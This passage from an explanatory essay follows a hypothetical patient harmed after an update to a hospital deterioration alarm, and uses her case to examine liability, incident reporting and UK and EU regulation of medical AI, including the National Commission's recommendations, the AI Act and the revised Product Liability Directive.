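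An investigator could run Mrs Doyle's record through version 4 to find out whether the update made any difference. If the old version would have sounded at one o'clock, the update probably delayed her treatment. If it would also have stayed silent, the update is irrelevant to her case, even if it harmed other people. The test is possible only if somebody kept version 4 and logged the data the alarm received that night.

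She might not be compensated even if it were clear who was responsible. In an English negligence claim, she would generally have to show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If prompt treatment prevents the injury in only 40% of such patients, her claim could fail even if the manufacturer, the hospital and the nurse all made mistakes, so liability is a poor guide to who needs to change their practice.

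### Why blame falls on clinicians

An investigator will probably find the late check first, because the record shows when it was due, when it happened and who did it, but has no entry for an alarm that never sounded. Marketing also directs attention to staff, because a company that sells its alarm as support for a professional's decision can argue afterwards that the professional made it. The American exemption for decision support, described earlier, rests on a similar assumption.

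The argument that clinicians absorb too much blame starts from the principle that people should answer for what they could have known and changed. Clinicians often can't tell when an output is wrong, as the experiments with planted errors showed. But because they act last, others hold them accountable for the result. The people who could have prevented the error then have less reason to do so.

The last step matters most for safety but is also the least certain, because manufacturers still have reputations and customers to lose. The concern is widespread, though. One public body wanted responsibility to be explicit "rather than implicitly pushed onto frontline clinicians", according to the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), a summary of responses collected by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. The industry association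 techUK reports in *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that unclear liability also frightens the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it.

The argument is weaker when it concerns money. An NHS hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so Mrs Doyle's nurse would be very unlikely to pay damages herself. American doctors are more exposed to personal lawsuits, though insurance usually pays. The nurse would face an internal investigation and perhaps a referral to her professional regulator, which could end her career. In the NHS, then, the burden that falls too heavily on clinicians is mainly accountability.

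The usual reply is that professionals must remain answerable for their judgement. Health professionals who responded to the call for evidence stressed this themselves, and patients expected a human clinician to check decisions that involve AI. If "the alarm didn't go off" were a complete defence, staff would have less reason to look at the patient, and automation bias would probably get worse.

That reply is right about the things a clinician can check. The nurse should have to explain the late check, and the hospital should have to explain why she had nobody to help her. But it would be absurd to blame her for not noticing that version 5 underestimates risk in kidney disease.

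Liability is harder to decide when a doctor reads a recommendation, checks its sources and still follows wrong advice. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and many of the dermatology physicians described earlier made this mistake. Requiring doctors to catch every such error would set a standard that competent people can't meet. Excusing the doctor seems fairer, but the patient then needs somebody else to claim against.

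### Reporting an incident that nobody recognises

A regulator can connect Mrs Doyle's case with others only if somebody reports it. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Individual doctors and nurses may report but don't have to. These rules don't cover decision support that falls outside the FDA's definition of a device.

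British manufacturers have similar duties towards the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died. Staff, patients and relatives can report voluntarily through the Yellow Card scheme, which many people know only for reporting the side effects of medicines. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* notes that many clinicians do not know the scheme already covers AI-enabled medical devices.

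All these duties depend on somebody suspecting the device. A wrong score is harder to suspect than a broken infusion pump, because a 38 that should have been 55 looks like any other score, and staff can attribute the harm to the patient's existing illness. They may also not know that the score came from AI, or that the AI's version changed two days earlier. The seven-year fault in the QRISK2 heart calculator shows that even an error affecting hundreds of thousands of people can go unnoticed for years.

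Suppose 200 hospitals install version 5, and it causes one extra missed deterioration in each of them every two months. That is 100 a month across the country, but staff on any single ward would not see a pattern. If staff recognise and report one in 20, the regulator receives five reports a month. One might mention the alarm, another a staff shortage and a third only late treatment for sepsis. To connect them, the regulator would need the product and version in every report and somebody to read the reports together.

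A hospital could improve its own reports with fairly little effort. After any unexpected deterioration, staff could record what the alarm displayed, which version was running and whether the data feed was working, even if nobody thinks the software was at fault. Most of these entries would be irrelevant, but investigators of later cases could use them for comparison, and nurses wouldn't have to diagnose a software fault before reporting one.

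### The UK National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an eye specialist who studies regulation, and its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses.

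Most respondents were dissatisfied with the current rules. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% disagreed that the framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more surveillance of products after sale. Mondaq reports that 77% to 88% of each group of respondents found the legal framework for liability insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. These people chose to respond, so the percentages don't measure opinion among the public or the professions.

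Respondents agreed far less about the remedy. Some thought the professional who uses the system should be liable for harm, others the care provider and others the manufacturer. Many wanted to divide liability according to the circumstances. One health professional proposed that it should depend on who had control, whether they relied on the system reasonably and whether the safeguards were adequate. By that test, the manufacturer would bear most of the liability for Mrs Doyle's injury and the hospital some of it. The nurse would bear little, because it was reasonable to rely on the alarm, though less reasonable to leave the check until four.

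The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the Commission heard from more than 12,000 people over the year, including 78 members of the public who took part in workshops. Four of the recommendations are directly relevant to a case like Mrs Doyle's.

The first is lifecycle monitoring, which means checking a product continuously in real use instead of approving it once before sale. The Commission also wants more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance. The maker of Mrs Doyle's alarm might then have had to track what happened to kidney patients after the update, but it would have needed outcome data from hospitals. *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, on Mondaq, warns that the change would burden organisations that use AI with collecting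 performance data and acting on it. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, thinks the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do this.

Staged authorisation would allow a new model to be used early under close supervision. The manufacturer would work with care providers that can show they are ready for AI, and would collect evidence before getting fuller authorisation. This is a sensible way to learn about a product, but the evidence would come from unusually well-prepared hospitals. An alarm that works where a data team reads every warning may do much worse where the warnings go to a mailbox nobody reads. The MHRA would need results from some ordinary hospitals before the final stage.

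The Commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and care providers to set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A good contract could have required the supplier to give results for each major group of patients with every update, and the hospital to name the person who reads the warnings at weekends. Large hospitals may be able to negotiate such terms, but a care home with 50 residents will probably get the supplier's standard contract. A national model contract would help it more than advice to negotiate.

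Finally, members of the public should be able to look up a device's safety information, including adverse incidents. A relative could then find out whether other hospitals had reported problems with the same alarm. Raw counts would be easy to misread, because a product with 20 reports may be more dangerous than one with two, or it may have ten times as many users or users who report problems more conscientiously. The database would also have to show how widely hospitals use each product.

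Some software currently gets very little scrutiny before sale. The Commission found that manufacturers place many AI-enabled products in Class I, the lowest risk class, on their own declaration, so the regulator has a limited understanding of their risks. The Commission wants a new classification system and, for products risky enough to need it, some oversight beyond self-registration.

### What the government has accepted and what is law

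On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This didn't change the law. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), points out that the response introduces no immediate legal changes. It and another law firm, Gowling WLG, in *AI In Healthcare* (2026), describe what the government has promised so far:

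| Subject | Promise |
|---|---|
| Updates to AI devices | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
| Which software is a medical device, and in which risk class | Consultation by spring 2027, then secondary legislation |
| Monitoring after sale | Stronger surveillance and clearer requirements for evidence |
| Staged authorisation | The MHRA will explore possible routes |
| Division of responsibilities | A working group of regulators, health bodies and others |
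| Compensation and other redress for patients | The health department will work with the Patient Safety Commissioner |
| Adverse incidents | A public search tool |
| Enforcement | The MHRA will explore additional powers |

Several of these are promises to explore something, which a government can keep without changing anything. For example, the Commission wanted fines for manufacturers that break the rules, but the MHRA only has to consider new powers. The working group will clarify what each party must do within existing legal remits, so it can't create new duties for manufacturers or new rights for patients.

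The MHRA expects to publish a full timetable by spring 2027, with annual progress reports. Parliament may also give the government broader powers. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) explains that the Health Bill would allow a licensing system in which the MHRA might assess devices itself, instead of relying on the approved bodies that do so now. The bill leaves the details to later regulations.

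In the meantime, the MHRA can test ideas in AI Airlock, a programme that lets manufacturers try new products under controlled conditions and identify their limitations. The MHRA's *AI tools that could detect diseases earlier selected for next phase* announced seven technologies for the second phase, including tools to speed up bowel cancer tests and detect skin cancer. Applications for the third phase opened on the day of the government's response. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) describes the third phase's focus as surveillance after sale and safe management throughout a device's life. An update like version 5 would make a good test. The MHRA could ask a manufacturer to release one with a known weakness into a simulated hospital and measure how long the hospital's monitoring takes to find it.

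If Mrs Doyle's injury happened before any of these reforms became law, her lawyers would have to use the existing rules. She couldn't sue the alarm, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has confirmed. The taskforce was preparing a statement on liability for harm caused by AI, which may make the existing law easier to apply but can't create a new right to compensation.

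### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further by writing duties into law, although most of those for medical AI don't apply yet. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. That covers much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act calls the manufacturer a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer", so a hospital or care home is usually a deployer.

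A manufacturer of a high-risk system must:

- identify the system's risks and reduce them throughout its life
- use suitable data to train and test it
- design it to keep logs automatically
- give users instructions that explain its accuracy, limits and known risks
- design it so that people can oversee it effectively
- monitor its performance after sale and correct faults

A hospital must follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. It must also assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system.

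The Act's human oversight rules require the manufacturer to enable the person overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it safely. That person must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Pakistani trial with trained doctors suggests that this last requirement is the hardest to satisfy. A manufacturer could comply by putting a warning in the manual, but that would probably do very little. Regulators would learn more by asking for a test of whether typical users catch errors.

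In Mrs Doyle's case, the duties would fall on the right people. The manufacturer's instructions would have to describe the alarm's performance for specific groups of patients where appropriate, so leaving out the result for kidney patients would be hard to defend. If version 5 were a substantial modification that the original assessment hadn't anticipated, it would need a new assessment before release. The hospital would have to explain why nobody with authority to suspend the alarm was reading its warnings. The nurse could reasonably ask what training and support she had received.

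These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus amendments, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. For the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, they apply from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market when its date arrives generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, so a hospital could use an older alarm outside these rules for years.

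The Act's coverage is also unclear for some products. The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems. Arnold & Porter report that the trade association MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine fixed rules with AI.

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. None of that money goes to the patient, and the right to an explanation under Article 86 doesn't provide compensation either.

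### The new Product Liability Directive

An injured person in the EU can seek compensation under a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by that date. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm.

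Lawyers disputed whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software that didn't come on a disc or inside a machine. The new one settles this by defining software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on another company's servers. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

Under the directive, manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of Mrs Doyle's alarm therefore couldn't avoid a claim by pointing out that version 4 had worked well. If it had sold the alarm in 2024, her lawyers might first have to argue that version 5 changed the product substantially enough for the new directive to apply.

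Proving a defect in software would normally require the claimant to examine evidence that only the manufacturer has. The directive eases this in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
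3. If it does comply but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The court must then presume whichever of these the claimant couldn't prove.
4. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

For Mrs Doyle, the most useful disclosure would be the manufacturer's test results for kidney patients. They wouldn't decide the case, because a lower detection rate for one group doesn't necessarily make a product legally defective. A court would ask whether the alarm provided the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account the information supplied with it. Since the release note mentioned only an improvement, the hospital had good reason to expect version 5 to be at least as good for her as version 4. The manufacturer could still rebut the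 causal link by showing that version 4 wouldn't have sounded either.

This helps people who can't check a system, particularly in elder care, because they no longer lose a claim automatically when the system is opaque. A daughter who buys a fall sensor for her father has no hospital contract, but if he is injured because the sensor is defective, he can claim against the manufacturer. The family would still have to show that the sensor was defective and not merely imperfect, since even a good sensor misses some falls.

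The directive doesn't cover careless use. If the hospital ignored a warning, or a doctor followed advice that any competent doctor would have rejected, the patient has to claim under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. The UK no longer has to adopt EU directives, and Britain's 1987 law on defective products still leaves it unclear whether downloaded software counts as a product. A patient in Dublin might therefore have a much easier claim than one in Liverpool injured by the same version of the same alarm.

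### Dividing the cost

When a manufacturer and a hospital are both legally responsible for the same injury, the patient can often recover the whole amount from either, and the one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. This spares the patient a long dispute over each party's share of responsibility. Depending on their contract, the hospital may still bear most of the cost.

Suppose a court awards Mrs Doyle £400,000 and finds the manufacturer 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. By those shares the manufacturer should pay £280,000. But suppose the hospital has paid Mrs Doyle in full, and its contract limits what it can recover from the manufacturer to one year's licence fee of £50,000. If a court upholds that limit, the hospital bears £350,000, even though the manufacturer could have prevented the injury most easily. The Commission's recommendation that contracts allocate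 responsibilities clearly would not prevent this, because a contract can state such a limit clearly. Hospitals that buy through a national framework could refuse such limits together, which few could do alone.

The EU directive doesn't allow a manufacturer to use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. Mrs Doyle could therefore claim the full amount directly from the manufacturer if she could prove a defect. Who finally pays might then depend more on whom she chooses to sue than on how responsible the court thinks each party is.

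A compensation fund, financed by manufacturers and care providers, would pay patients for harm from AI-supported care without requiring them to prove who was at fault. Patients would get money sooner, and staff might be more willing to report mistakes if their reports no longer helped build a case against them. Unless the fund covered all avoidable harm in care, it would still have to decide whether the software contributed to the injury.

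The main objection to the fund is that a manufacturer has less reason to test its updates if it pays the same contribution whatever happens. The fund could charge more to companies whose products cause more harm, as insurers do, but counting only reported incidents would reward companies whose failures nobody notices. It could instead investigate a random sample of unexpected deteriorations at hospitals that use each product, and rerun each patient's record on the current and previous versions. That would cost money, but it would find patients like Mrs Doyle even when everyone involved thought the only mistake was a late check.
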